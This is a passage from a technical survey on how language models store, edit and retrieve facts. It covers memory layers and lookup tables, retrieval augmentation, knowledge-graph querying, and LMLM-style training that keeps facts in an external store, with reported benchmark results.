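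The mismatch makes the result harder to interpret. The model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score, or about 15 points, whereas the mixture-of-experts model, which never had a table, scored 48.8. So ordinary weights can hold most of these facts when a model is trained without a table. The other layers of the model with a table learned to depend on it, perhaps to identify the subject of a question as well as to supply facts about it.

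Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, studied DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model in which lookup tables take up 40% of the stored model. When they set the tables to zero, accuracy on PopQA fell by 36.8 points, from 52.4 to 15.6. The model fabricated well-formed answers rather than stop answering.

The same researchers also compressed the tables to about one bit per number. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the original model correctly answered Anthony Burgess, but the compressed one answered Ellen Gilchrist. Accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular. The gate values hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.989 with the originals. The gates opened almost exactly as wide for damaged rows as for intact ones, so an open gate is no evidence that the row's content is correct.

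### Adding facts to the slots

When engineers train a finished model on new facts, it often loses old ones, because the training changes weights that every input uses. A memory layer gives them a way to limit the change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, update only the slots that are specific to the new text. They score each slot i by

(reads of i / all reads) × log((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1)).

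The reads are those the model makes on the current batch of new text. B is the number of batches in a sample of general text, here 1,000, and bᵢ is the number of those batches on which the model reads slot i at least once. A slot that the model reads on every general batch scores zero, however often it is read on the new text. The method trains only the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

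The researchers taught 1,000 facts from TriviaQA to a model with a 1.3-billion-parameter base, one fact at a time, using many paraphrases of each. With sparse memory finetuning, they changed at most 500 of the model's million memory slots per step. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions. Training all the weights cut the model's F1 score there by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added to the existing ones, cut it by 71%. Sparse memory finetuning cut it by only 11% and taught the model at least as many of the new facts. The sparse method used a different optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) from the other two, but it also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

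The experiment also showed how widely a fact is spread. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that the model read both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. The length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban had 477 such slots, although training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. Training every slot that the model read for the new text caused much more forgetting, probably because some slots also help with grammar or general knowledge.

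Four researchers at the University of Michigan tested the method twice in 2026, both times by adding memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small model that had already been trained. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), they replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers and retrained the memory layers on general text before adding facts. The sparse method learned new facts with little forgetting, but the best rule for choosing slots depended on the dataset.

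Their second study, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), trained the model on medical exam questions and used TriviaQA to measure forgetting. The sparse rows below use a new rule for choosing slots, and the figures are percent accuracy.

| Method | Medical questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4 | 25.6 |
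| Sparse, memory added beside feed-forward layers | 36.9 | 25.2 |
| Sparse, memory in place of feed-forward layers | 35.4 | 17.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 |
| Training all weights | 39.8 | 16.3 |

The sparse method forgot least when the original feed-forward layers stayed in place, but it also learned only about half as much as the alternatives, so some of its advantage may come from changing the model less. With the slot-choosing rule from Lin and colleagues, the gain on medical questions was just 0.2 points. The study doesn't reproduce the original result, in which the sparse method forgot less without learning less. It covers one small model and one subject, and the researchers describe it as work in progress.

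### The five tests

Neither kind of table passes the test of isolated writing, because slots do not correspond one-to-one with facts. Sparse finetuning changes only the selected slots, so the 11% loss on other questions must come from questions for which the model also reads those slots.

In Engram, an address identifies a string of tokens. The rows for "Beats Music" are the same whether a user asks who owns the company or who founded it, so a change made for one answer can affect the other. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, developed a way to limit the damage. As in ROME, they first search for a change to the hidden state that makes the model give the new answer. They then divide that change among the rows that several rewordings of the question use, by minimizing

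‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖².

Matrix A records which n-grams each wording uses, B contains the desired change for each wording, and each row uⱼ of U is the change to one n-gram's entry. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common n-grams, which also appear in many unrelated texts. If two edits need different changes to the same entry, the formula gives a compromise.

On CounterFact, this method reached 99.5% efficacy and 97.0% generalization, while locality fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. A simpler method that trained the rows at the subject's last token matched its locality but reached only 59.1% generalization, because rephrased questions often used rows it hadn't changed. These results are better than most editors get from ordinary weights, but they still come from balancing changes to shared entries. Cai and colleagues prove only a bound on the average disturbance to unrelated inputs, and only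 for tables whose rows the model adds up.

A memory layer does not return any one slot exactly, because its output blends dozens of them. Engram always fetches the same rows for a given n-gram, but different n-grams can share a row. Such a collision makes one vector "superimpose the semantics of multiple distinct n-grams", according to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026). Using eight hash functions helps, since two n-grams that share a row in one table will rarely share one in all eight. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) suggests that collisions may be useful because they average the vectors of similar n-grams. However, it is unclear why similar n-grams would collide often, since a hash function assigns rows without regard to meaning.

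A row can also mix several meanings without any collision. The word "bank" has the same address in a sentence about money as in one about a river, unless the one or two tokens before it differ. In *MoME*, Li, Sigal and Liao (2026) give each token several slots and let the hidden state choose among them. They compared these choices across pairs of sentences containing the same word, at 144 points where the network chooses a slot. At 117 of those points, the choices were on average more alike when the word had the same meaning in both sentences. This separates meanings better, but the address again depends on what the network has computed from the context, so an error in that computation can lead to the wrong slot.

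Neither design can report that a key is missing. An ordinary hash table can, because it stores each key beside its value and checks that the key matches. Engram stores only the values, so every n-gram, including an invented company name, maps to some row. The closest equivalent is a gate near zero, but that only removes the table's contribution, and the rest of the network still produces an answer, as it did when Chen and colleagues set the tables to zero.

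Neither design guarantees faithful output. The table returns a vector rather than a statement, and the network adds it to a hidden state that later layers can change in any way. Deleting a row also doesn't ensure that a fact is gone from the model, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still answered about 16% of PopQA questions correctly with all its tables set to zero.

### A return to reconstruction

In September 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues introduced MemoryAthena, a system that moves away from separate entries. They describe memory as "reconstruction rather than literal readout" and ask whether the vector a model reads has to come from a table, or whether a small network could generate a useful one.

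One experiment compared three sources of memory attached to Mistral 7B, with the model's weights left unchanged. The first reads an Engram table directly, the second generates a new vector from the rows it retrieves, and the third generates a vector from the model's hidden states without using the table. On five sets of questions, direct reading scored 37.7 on average, compared with 35.4 and 33.2 for the two that generate vectors. The gap was large on TriviaQA, where direct reading scored 69.3 and generating from retrieved rows scored 58.6.

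A combination did better than any single source. At each token, a small trained network estimates whether a generated vector g would predict the following text better than the table's vector e. If so, the model uses

r = e + α(g − e),

where α is between 0 and 1 and increases with the estimated benefit. Otherwise it uses e alone. This raised the average to 39.3 and TriviaQA to 70.7. On three of the five sets, the source that never consults the table supplied about three quarters of the combined vector. The best version of the system therefore relied mostly on content that no one could find, edit or delete as an entry.

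The combination made the model better at answering trivia but not at avoiding common falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat such falsehoods, Mistral 7B scored 32.1 without added memory and 31.7 with MemoryAthena. In earlier results that Li and colleagues quote for comparison, retrieving text from an outside collection raised the TruthfulQA score to 35.5 but lowered the TriviaQA score from 57.7 to 54.2.

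## The view that facts should be retrieved as text

A table inside a network returns a vector, which nobody can read. Retrieval augmentation keeps facts outside the network as ordinary text. When a user asks a question, the system fetches passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its usual name, RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They argued that people can read and write a memory made of raw text.

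To demonstrate this, they asked one model about 82 leadership posts, such as President of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a copy of Wikipedia from 2016, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly. With a copy from 2018, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. When the copy and the year didn't match, it got 12% and 4% right. The researchers updated dozens of answers by replacing the text, without changing the model's weights.

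Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, add that updating a database takes far less computation than retraining a model. Operators can delete private or offensive text from the database, and users can inspect the passages retrieved for an answer.

### From document to answer

The first step is to split the documents into chunks. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Google's *File Search*, a current retrieval service for developers, does the same with uploaded files, and one of its examples uses chunks of up to 200 tokens that overlap by up to 20. Each chunk keeps the author's exact words, but splitting can separate a sentence from the context needed to understand it. "The company bought it in 2014" is of little use if the company and what it bought are named only in the previous chunk.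 Overlap makes this less likely but stores some text twice, so any correction to that text has to be made in both copies.

An embedding model, a second neural network, then turns each chunk into a vector that serves as its key. The vector only approximates the chunk's meaning. But each chunk has its own vector and text, so adding or deleting a chunk leaves the others unchanged. Replacing the embedding model, however, would change every key.

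The system turns the question into a vector q and searches for chunks whose vectors d have a large dot product with q. Lewis and colleagues turned these dot products into probabilities, with p(chunk | question) proportional to exp(d·q). Comparing q with all 21 million vectors would be slow, so they used an index that checks only likely candidates and can miss the best match. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the candidates. Each of these steps estimates relevance and can leave out the passage that holds the answer.

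The system then copies the selected chunks into the model's input word for word. From there, the model processes them with the same weights as any other text. In one version of the original RAG, it reads each passage separately and the system combines the results:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage).

The last term comes from the whole language model, including whatever it learned in training. So the record stays exact until the model reads it, but the answer is a reconstruction.

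Suppose the values in the two-fact memory are the sentences "Apple owns Beats Music" and "Meta owns Instagram", and the system retrieves the one with the best-matching key. The query about the company that isn't in the memory still selects Instagram's entry, as it did in the memory layer. But because the sentence names Instagram, a model can recognize that it is about a different company and decline to answer, although it might not.

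The protected unit here is a passage rather than a single fact. Google's service lets a developer delete a document by name, but a passage usually contains several facts, and other passages may repeat them. To remove the fact that Apple owns Beats, an editor would have to find every passage that mentions it and rewrite each one without losing its other facts.

### Adding retrieved material at the output

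Researchers have also tried adding retrieved material late in the model's computation. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a store, kNN-LM, with one entry for every word of a text. Each key is a vector from the model's last layer representing the text so far, and its value is the next word. A collection of Wikipedia articles produced 103 million entries.

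At each step, the system finds the 1,024 entries whose keys are closest to the current vector. It gives closer entries more weight and adds up the weights for each word, which produces the probabilities p_kNN. It then blends these with the model's own probabilities, p_LM:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x),

where x is the text so far and y is a possible next word. On the Wikipedia articles, λ = 0.25 worked best.

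One test sentence described a singer who made her operatic debut "as Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word was "Carmen". The model alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167, and the retrieved entries gave it 0.624. The blend is

0.25 × 0.624 + 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.28.

The entry with the most weight came from a sentence about operas that Gustav Mahler brought to a theatre, "including Bizet's *Carmen*". The entry records exactly which word followed a similar piece of text, but it contains nothing about the singer's debut.

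With this formula, the model's prediction can also override a perfect lookup. Suppose the store gives "Apple" a probability of 1 as the owner of Beats, while the model gives "Sony" 0.5 and "Apple" 0.1. Then "Apple" gets 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 and "Sony" gets 0.375, so the most probable answer is wrong.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether weights could replace the store. They trained a second model until it could predict every word of its training text, then blended its predictions with those of the original. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. The comparison seems to favour separate records, but *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's internal representations gave 55% of the store's benefit without any retrieval. Approximate search also worked better than exact search.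 Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on finding the right record.

### Adding it in the middle layers

Borgeaud and colleagues chose a point between input and output for their system, RETRO. It divides text into chunks of 64 tokens and, for each one, retrieves similar chunks together with the text that followed them. The largest database held 1.75 trillion tokens. A small network converts the retrieved text into vectors, and extra attention steps in every third layer, starting at the sixth, read from them. If the rows of Y are those vectors and h is the hidden state, each step computes

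softmax(YKQᵀh)YV,

where K, Q and V are learned matrices. The result is a weighted average over all the retrieved tokens, so RETRO stores exact text but reads it as a blend, much as a memory layer does with its slots.

RETRO also shows that retrieval can be added to a model without changing the knowledge already stored in its weights. In one experiment, the researchers froze an existing model and trained only the added parts, less than 10% of the weights. With retrieval switched off, the model performed exactly as before.

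The largest RETRO model answered 45.5% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval. Another system, whose decoder attends directly to the encoded passages, scored 51.4%. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that RETRO relied too little on the retrieved text, and suggest that future work look for ways to force it to rely on the text more.

### Turning the records back into weights

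kNN-LM is slow and needs a lot of storage. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, replaced its store with a neural network that imitates it. They first ran the retriever over the training text and saved p_kNN for each position, leaving out that position's own entry. Then they trained a stack of eight feed-forward layers, with about a billion parameters, to produce the same probabilities from the model's hidden state. The training minimizes

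0.4 × KL(p_kNN ‖ p_MLP) − 0.6 × log p_MLP(w).

KL measures how far the network's probabilities, p_MLP, are from the retriever's, and w is the word that actually came next. At inference, p_MLP replaces p_kNN in the blending formula.

A 40-terabyte store covering 5 billion tokens became a 4-gigabyte network. The network produced its first token 2.5 times faster than RAG and 5.6 times faster than kNN-LM. When attached to Mistral 7B, it averaged 36.1 across five sets of questions, compared with 33.4 for RAG and 32.6 for kNN-LM. RAG did better on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, scoring 29.8 to the network's 24.1.

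kNN-LM and MLP Memory use the same blending formula, so comparing them shows what is lost when records become weights. In a test with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, kNN-LM's retriever gave a probability above zero to 251 tokens on average, because the others appeared in none of the retrieved entries. MLP Memory gave some probability to every token. An engineer can list the entries behind a kNN-LM prediction and delete one without changing the keys and values of the others, but cannot do this in MLP Memory because it has no entries.

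Wei and colleagues give an example in which the next word was "Mexico". The language model alone gave it a probability of 0.01, kNN-LM gave it 0.07 and MLP Memory gave it 0.45. MLP Memory did better here than kNN-LM, which it imitates, but no set of records accounts for the extra probability. An engineer can detach MLP Memory from the language model, but the facts inside it are no more separate from each other than those in an ordinary feed-forward layer. A design therefore stops storing records once it has no entries that someone can find and delete, even if its answers improve.

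### How systems retrieve in 2026

Current systems mostly put retrieved text in the input, as RAG did, but the model now controls the search. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a typical loop in which the model identifies what information is missing, writes a query and reads the passages returned. It repeats this until it has enough to answer. OpenAI lets GPT-6.2 Astra search the web, open a page and look for text within it. The developer can see the pages the answer cites and a complete list of the pages the model consulted.

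Models can also filter what they find. Since February 2026, Claude has been able to write and run code that discards irrelevant parts of search results before the rest enters its input. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Because the model receives only what its code keeps, a mistake in the code could remove a passage the model needs.

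Some agents need no embeddings to search text. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 command-line tools such as grep, which prints every line that contains a given string. On BrowseComp-Plus, where answers depend on clues scattered across a fixed collection of documents, the agent's accuracy was 80.0% with these tools, compared with 69.0% with an embedding-based search tool, and the cost was 29% lower. Most of the gain came from closer reading of the documents the agent found, not from finding more of the right ones.

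*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) also found that grep was generally more accurate than vector search, on 116 questions about past conversations. But the scores depended strongly on the software that ran the model and passed it the search results.

Grep does an exact search of the text, which doesn't need to be split or embedded first. It can return nothing, which a nearest-vector search cannot do unless it has a minimum score. But an empty result shows only that the string is absent, because a document may state the same fact in other words.

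### What remains in the weights

These systems protect the passages, but they don't remove the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training), which still shapes the answer. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the original RAG model was still right 11.8% of the time, whereas a system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. They counted this as an advantage, but the same ability lets a model give a wrong answer that no passage supports.

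Even when a retrieved passage contains the answer, the model may not take all of it from the passage. Lewis and colleagues had RAG write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway from passages that mentioned his novels. The passages strongly influenced the first token of each title, but their influence levelled off after that. Given only "The Sun", the same kind of model without retrieval completed the title as *The Sun Also Rises*. The passage seems to have prompted the model to complete a title already stored in its weights.

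In current systems, the model may answer without consulting a store. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a question depends on current or changing information but answers directly when it concerns "established facts". OpenAI's newer interface also leaves the choice to the model. This saves time and money, but it means that a settled fact, such as the author of a well-known novel, may come entirely from the weights. Developers can tell the model to search more readily or to use only the retrieved text, as a prompt in *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) does: "Do not use any information that is not present in the documents." Because the model receives this instruction as input text, it can make unsupported answers less likely but doesn't block access to the weights.

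Deleting a passage from the database likewise leaves whatever the weights hold about the same fact. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest training the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the weights, so that private information would exist only in the database. This could work for a detail that appears in one document, but not for a fact that thousands of documents repeat, such as the capital of France, because the model can still learn it from their combined effect.

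## The view that facts belong in a structured store the model is trained to query

With text retrieval, someone editing a fact has to work with passages that mix several facts, and the model still holds its own version of those facts in its weights. Some researchers therefore store each fact as a separate database entry and train the model to query the database. A group at Cornell University also trains models from the start not to memorize what the database holds.

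In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell (2025) base their argument on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. Their example is a sentence that gives Napoleon's date of birth, birthplace and mother's name. Everyone has a mother and was born somewhere, so a model can use that knowledge in many other sentences. The date and the names apply only to Napoleon, and memorizing them uses up weights without helping the model with anyone else.

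Limited model capacity is another argument for a structured store. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) cites earlier estimates that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters could hold 1.2 billion bits. YAGO, one of the databases the paper uses, contains 109 million facts about 49 million entities. Identifying one of those entities takes about 25.5 bits, so storing all the facts could take up to 2.8 billion bits. The real figure is probably lower, because many facts are easy to guess from others, but a small model would still have little room left for language.

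YAGO is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Beats Music, owned by, Apple). Like the dictionary in the two-fact example, it keeps entries separate, and a lookup shows when one is missing. The difficulty is connecting it to a model that writes sentences.

### Triples as vectors

*KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) feeds the triples into the model's attention layers. A separate encoder turns a phrase such as "the owner of Beats Music" into a key and "Apple" into a value. Trained matrices then convert both into vectors the size that the language model uses for one token. The language model's original weights stay frozen.

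At each attention layer, the tokens of the question attend to the triples as well as to the tokens before them. The output is

y = (Σ aₘvₘ + Σ bᵢuᵢ) / (Σ aₘ + Σ bᵢ),

where vₘ is the value of triple m and uᵢ is the value of token i in the prompt. The weights aₘ and bᵢ grow exponentially with how well each key matches the query.

The triples don't attend to each other, so an engineer can replace one triple's key and value without changing the other stored vectors. But what the model reads for other facts can still shift slightly, because every aₘ appears in the denominator. Wang and colleagues trained with at most 100 triples at a time. To keep a larger store from outweighing the question, they multiply each aₘ by 100/M, where M is the number of triples, so each triple in a store of 10,000 counts for a hundredth as much as it would in a store of 100.

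This design fitted more than 10,000 triples into an 8-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. Some of the training questions had no answer in the store, and from these the model learned to reply that it couldn't find relevant information, though nothing in the formula guarantees that it will. Wang and colleagues tested it on sets of 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable. As the store grew, the model began to refuse questions it could have answered, but it still refused about the same share of the unanswerable ones.

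The encoded entry is unreadable and inexact because the encoder compresses the object of a triple into a vector of fixed length, however long the object is. On data made from Enron's emails, the model's answers kept the meaning of the original text but often changed its wording and details. Wang and colleagues accept this for descriptions but call it a problem when users need exact names or numbers, which are the facts people most often want to look up.

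### Restricting the model to paths in the graph

Another approach leaves the triples as text and limits what the model can write. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, start from the entities named in a question and collect every path of up to two triples that leads away from them. They write the paths as sentences and store them in a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a branch. As the model generates a path, the system multiplies the probability of each possible next token w by

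C(w | path so far) = 1 if a stored path continues with w, and 0 otherwise.

If the model has written "Beats Music → owned by →" and the graph lists Apple as the only owner, the only permitted continuation is "Apple", even if the model's weights give "Sony" a higher probability. The constraint guarantees that every triple in a finished path exists in the graph.

It does not guarantee that the path answers the question. If the graph doesn't record who founded Beats Music, the model must still complete one of the paths that exist, because C cannot indicate that a fact is missing. A valid path can also support a bad inference. In one example, Luo and colleagues conclude that Alice could be Charlie's mother because she is married to Bob, who is Charlie's father, but she could also be his stepmother.

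The constraint also doesn't apply to the proposed answers or the final answer. The model writes ten paths and proposes an answer for each. A general-purpose model then reads the paths and proposed answers and writes the final answer.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions that require a knowledge graph, WebQSP and the harder CWQ. When the system answered correctly, 100% of its paths existed in the graph. Its replies contained at least one correct answer for up to 92.6% of WebQSP questions and 75.8% of CWQ questions. So about a quarter of the CWQ replies contained no correct answer, even though the system had drawn on real paths.

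They describe the result as "zero hallucination", by which they mean that every path is fully grounded in the graph. When they removed the constraint in tests on CWQ, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correctly answered questions had a path that exists in the graph. In one case, the unconstrained model wrote a path giving Tampa as an American football player's birthplace, then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that path validity and answer accuracy are separate properties.

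*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) describes a related method that applies the constraint only while the model is writing a triple. Each triple must exist in the graph, but the model can write freely between triples. Here too, the entries stay readable and exact, but the text around them isn't protected.

### Training the model to ask

Crespin and colleagues built KARLA for organizations that already have a knowledge graph and want a language model to answer from it. They make the training text from the graph. A sampling procedure picks an entity and up to seven of its relations, favouring those it has used least. GPT-5 mini then writes an encyclopedia-style paragraph that states each fact once and marks the object of each triple. For YAGO, this produced 36,929 paragraphs covering 99 relations.

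The researchers train an existing model on these paragraphs to write a query whenever it is about to state a fact. Each relation has its own token, so the model can't query a relation that the graph doesn't define. In a version that wrote relation names as ordinary text, up to 10.9% of queries used names that didn't exist.

For the sentence "Beats Music is owned by", the process runs as follows:

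- The model writes the token for "owned by" and then the subject, "Beats Music".
- A search model proposes ten entities from the graph that might match the subject, and a small language model picks one.
- The system looks up the exact triple and inserts its object, "Apple", into the text, together with a short description of Apple. If several triples match, it picks one at random.
- If no triple matches, the system inserts a failure token, and the model completes the sentence from its own weights.

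The inserted object is an exact copy of the entry, and a reader can trace it to one triple. This makes KARLA the closest of the three designs to a protected unit. Its lookup returns a failure token when a fact is absent. However, Crespin and colleagues replaced 10% of the successful lookups in training with that token so that the model would learn to continue without a result. They could have used the token to teach it to decline to answer. They note that their grounding guarantee doesn't cover what the model writes after a failed query.

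KARLA's answers depend heavily on the graph. On the least popular subjects in PopQA, a 4-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 answered 80.9% of questions correctly with KARLA and 23.4% without any added training. KARLA's score fell to 24.7% when every query returned the failure token. A baseline that put all the triples about the subject into the model's input scored 56.2%. KARLA scored 67.0% without the short descriptions of entities, so they account for part of its lead over this baseline.

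The researchers tested longer answers with FactScore, in which a model writes biographies. A second model splits each biography into atomic claims, such as a single date or job, and checks them against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of claims with support. KARLA scored 58.9 at this size and the baseline 56.8. At the three other sizes, the baseline scored 0.1 to 1.8 points higher, although KARLA's biographies contained more claims. Even in the best case, about four in ten claims had no support.

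KARLA's advantage over the baseline was clearest when the graph contradicted the model's weights. Crespin and colleagues took 400 entities and gave each one all the facts of another entity of the same type, so Paris might receive London's population and area. Without further training, KARLA gave the new answer to 96.1% of 1,072 questions, compared with 87.3% for the baseline. The gap was widest for the most popular quarter of entities, at 95.6% against 77.8%. The model had probably learned most about these entities in training, and the baseline sometimes ignored the triple it was given and gave the old answer. KARLA's remaining errors came mainly from choosing the wrong relation or the wrong entity.

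KARLA can therefore override what a model has memorized, but the old facts remain in the weights.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

Zhao and colleagues at Cornell tried to stop the model from memorizing those facts. They named their design LMLM, which first stood for Large Memory Language Models and then for Limited Memory Language Models. The second name appears in the version published at ICLR, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026).

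They first marked the facts in the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents, a second model filtered out poor annotations, and a third was trained on the rest and then annotated the whole collection. Each marked fact became a database entry that links an entity and a relation to a value. The database held 54.6 million of these triples.

The annotation also adds a lookup to the text just before each fact. The sentence "Beats Music is owned by Apple" becomes

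Beats Music is owned by [lookup(Beats Music, owner) → Apple] Apple.

The researchers then trained a model from scratch to predict this text, with one change to the usual loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. For the tokens of the returned value, the "Apple" inside the brackets, mₜ is 0. For all other tokens it is 1. The model is therefore never penalized for failing to know who owns Beats Music. It is penalized if it doesn't start the lookup, if it asks for the wrong thing, or if it fails to write "Apple" after the brackets. By then the answer is already in front of it, so copying is easier than memorizing.

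In use, the model writes a query that may contain "owner" where the database has "parent company", so the system compares embeddings and returns the closest entry if the similarity is at least 0.6. This lets the lookup match different wordings but makes it less able to report that a fact is missing. In the two-fact memory, the query for a company that wasn't stored had a similarity of 0.96 to Instagram's key, so a lookup with a threshold of 0.6 would return "Meta".

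To check that masking worked, Zhao and colleagues tracked how well a model could predict the returned values as it trained on invented biographies. Its errors on these values fell quickly with the ordinary loss, a sign that it was memorizing them, but stayed high with the masked loss.

A model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 on FactScore when trained with LMLM and 14.0 when trained on the same text without lookups. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34.0. On T-REx, which tests whether a model can complete statements such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", LMLM raised the score from 52.0 to 58.1. When the researchers disconnected the database, LMLM scored 12.8 on FactScore and 38.5 on T-REx, so it could still complete well over a third of the T-REx statements, either from facts it had memorized or by guessing from the context. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge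 that some knowledge remains in the weights. They also write that LMLM "does not guarantee perfect factuality", because the database contains errors and the approximate matching can return the wrong entry, but that such errors are easy to trace.

### Querying with the hidden state

Many facts don't fit easily into an entity, a relation and a value, and a query of a few words leaves out most of the context. In July 2026, the same group introduced a successor that drops both restrictions. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores short pieces of text as values and uses the model's own hidden states as keys.

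Gemini 3.1 Pro first annotated 60,000 documents, marking each fact and writing a question that the fact answers. The researchers used these annotations to train two smaller models. One marks facts in the rest of the text. It only chooses where each fact starts and ends, so the stored text is always an exact copy of the source. The other model writes the questions.

The language model then trains on two tasks at once. It learns to predict the next token, again without any penalty on the returned fact, and it learns to form queries. For the second task, let f be the hidden state at the marker that opens a fact, and q the hidden state at the end of the matching question. Training minimizes

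−log [exp(f·q/τ) / Σ exp(f·qⱼ/τ)],

where the sum runs over all the questions in the batch and τ is a constant, set to 0.07. A second term does the same in the other direction, from questions to facts. The loss is low when f is closer to its own question than to any other. As a result, "The author of *Smoke* is" and "Who wrote *Smoke*?" should lead to similar vectors. The total loss adds a quarter of this one to the loss for predicting tokens.

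After training, the researchers run the model over the text again and save the hidden state at every marked fact as a key, with the exact words as its value. Doing this for Wikipedia produced about 240 million entries.

When the trained model writes the marker for a fact, the system takes the hidden state at that position, finds the closest key and inserts the text stored with it. The model doesn't write a query, so a lookup takes only one extra step. When asked who wrote the novel *Smoke*, the model wrote the marker, the system inserted "Lisa Unger", and the model continued with her name and a sentence about her. If no key has a similarity of at least 0.7 to the hidden state, the model continues without an inserted fact.

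Entries in this design are less clear than triples. The value is readable and exact, but the key is a vector, so someone who finds "Lisa Unger" in the store has to read the linked source document to learn which question the entry answers. Each entry is a protected unit in storage, but a fact stated in 50 articles can have 50 entries, each with its own key.

The user also sees the model's own wording rather than the exact copy. The researchers delete the inserted text before scoring, so a fact counts only if the model repeats it. The model usually does, but only because training made that likely. In KARLA, by contrast, the inserted object is part of the sentence.

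### What Co-LMLM gained

Feldman and colleagues compared Co-LMLM with an ordinary model of the same size (360 million parameters) trained on the same Wikipedia text. They also rebuilt LMLM with the same architecture and better annotations. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short, difficult questions, each with a single correct answer. All scores are percentages.

| Model (360M parameters) | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FactScore |
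|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| LMLM, rebuilt | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, store disabled | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

On SimpleQA Verified, the ordinary model answered 0.3% of the 1,000 questions correctly and Co-LMLM answered 21.2%. A version of Co-LMLM trained on more text reached 21.7%, which Feldman and colleagues note is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now older models. The test is designed to measure factual recall from a model's weights alone, so the comparison is between a small model with lookup and much larger models without it. The result is good evidence that lookup can replace size for this kind of question, but it doesn't show that Co-LMLM would outperform the larger models if they had a search tool.

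Almost the entire gain depends on the store. When the researchers disabled it by preventing Co-LMLM from writing the marker that starts a lookup, the model scored below the ordinary model on TriviaQA, PopQA and T-REx. The drop on T-REx is the best evidence that the training kept facts out of the weights, because the ordinary model completed 46.3% of the statements, while Co-LMLM without its store completed only 27.4%.

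FactScore is the exception. Without the store, Co-LMLM scored 18.7, still well above the ordinary model's 10.0. This may be because masking also changed what the model writes about when it can't look anything up, perhaps towards claims that are more often true. But the model still wrote biographies without the store, and more than four fifths of their claims had no support.

Even with the store connected, Co-LMLM had a FactScore of 34.2, so Wikipedia did not support about two thirds of the atomic claims in its biographies. The store was also built from Wikipedia, so missing source material is unlikely to explain most of the unsupported claims. The model decides when to look something up and generates the text between lookups as an ordinary language model would. Forcing a lookup before each short answer raised some scores by up to 9.3 points, although most errors on PopQA came from retrieving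 the wrong entry.

The score more than tripled, from 10.0 to 34.2, which is a large improvement for a model of this size. But most claims in these biographies are still unsupported, because keeping facts in exact, separate entries protects only those entries, and a long answer contains many claims that don't come from any entry.

### Compared with ordinary retrieval

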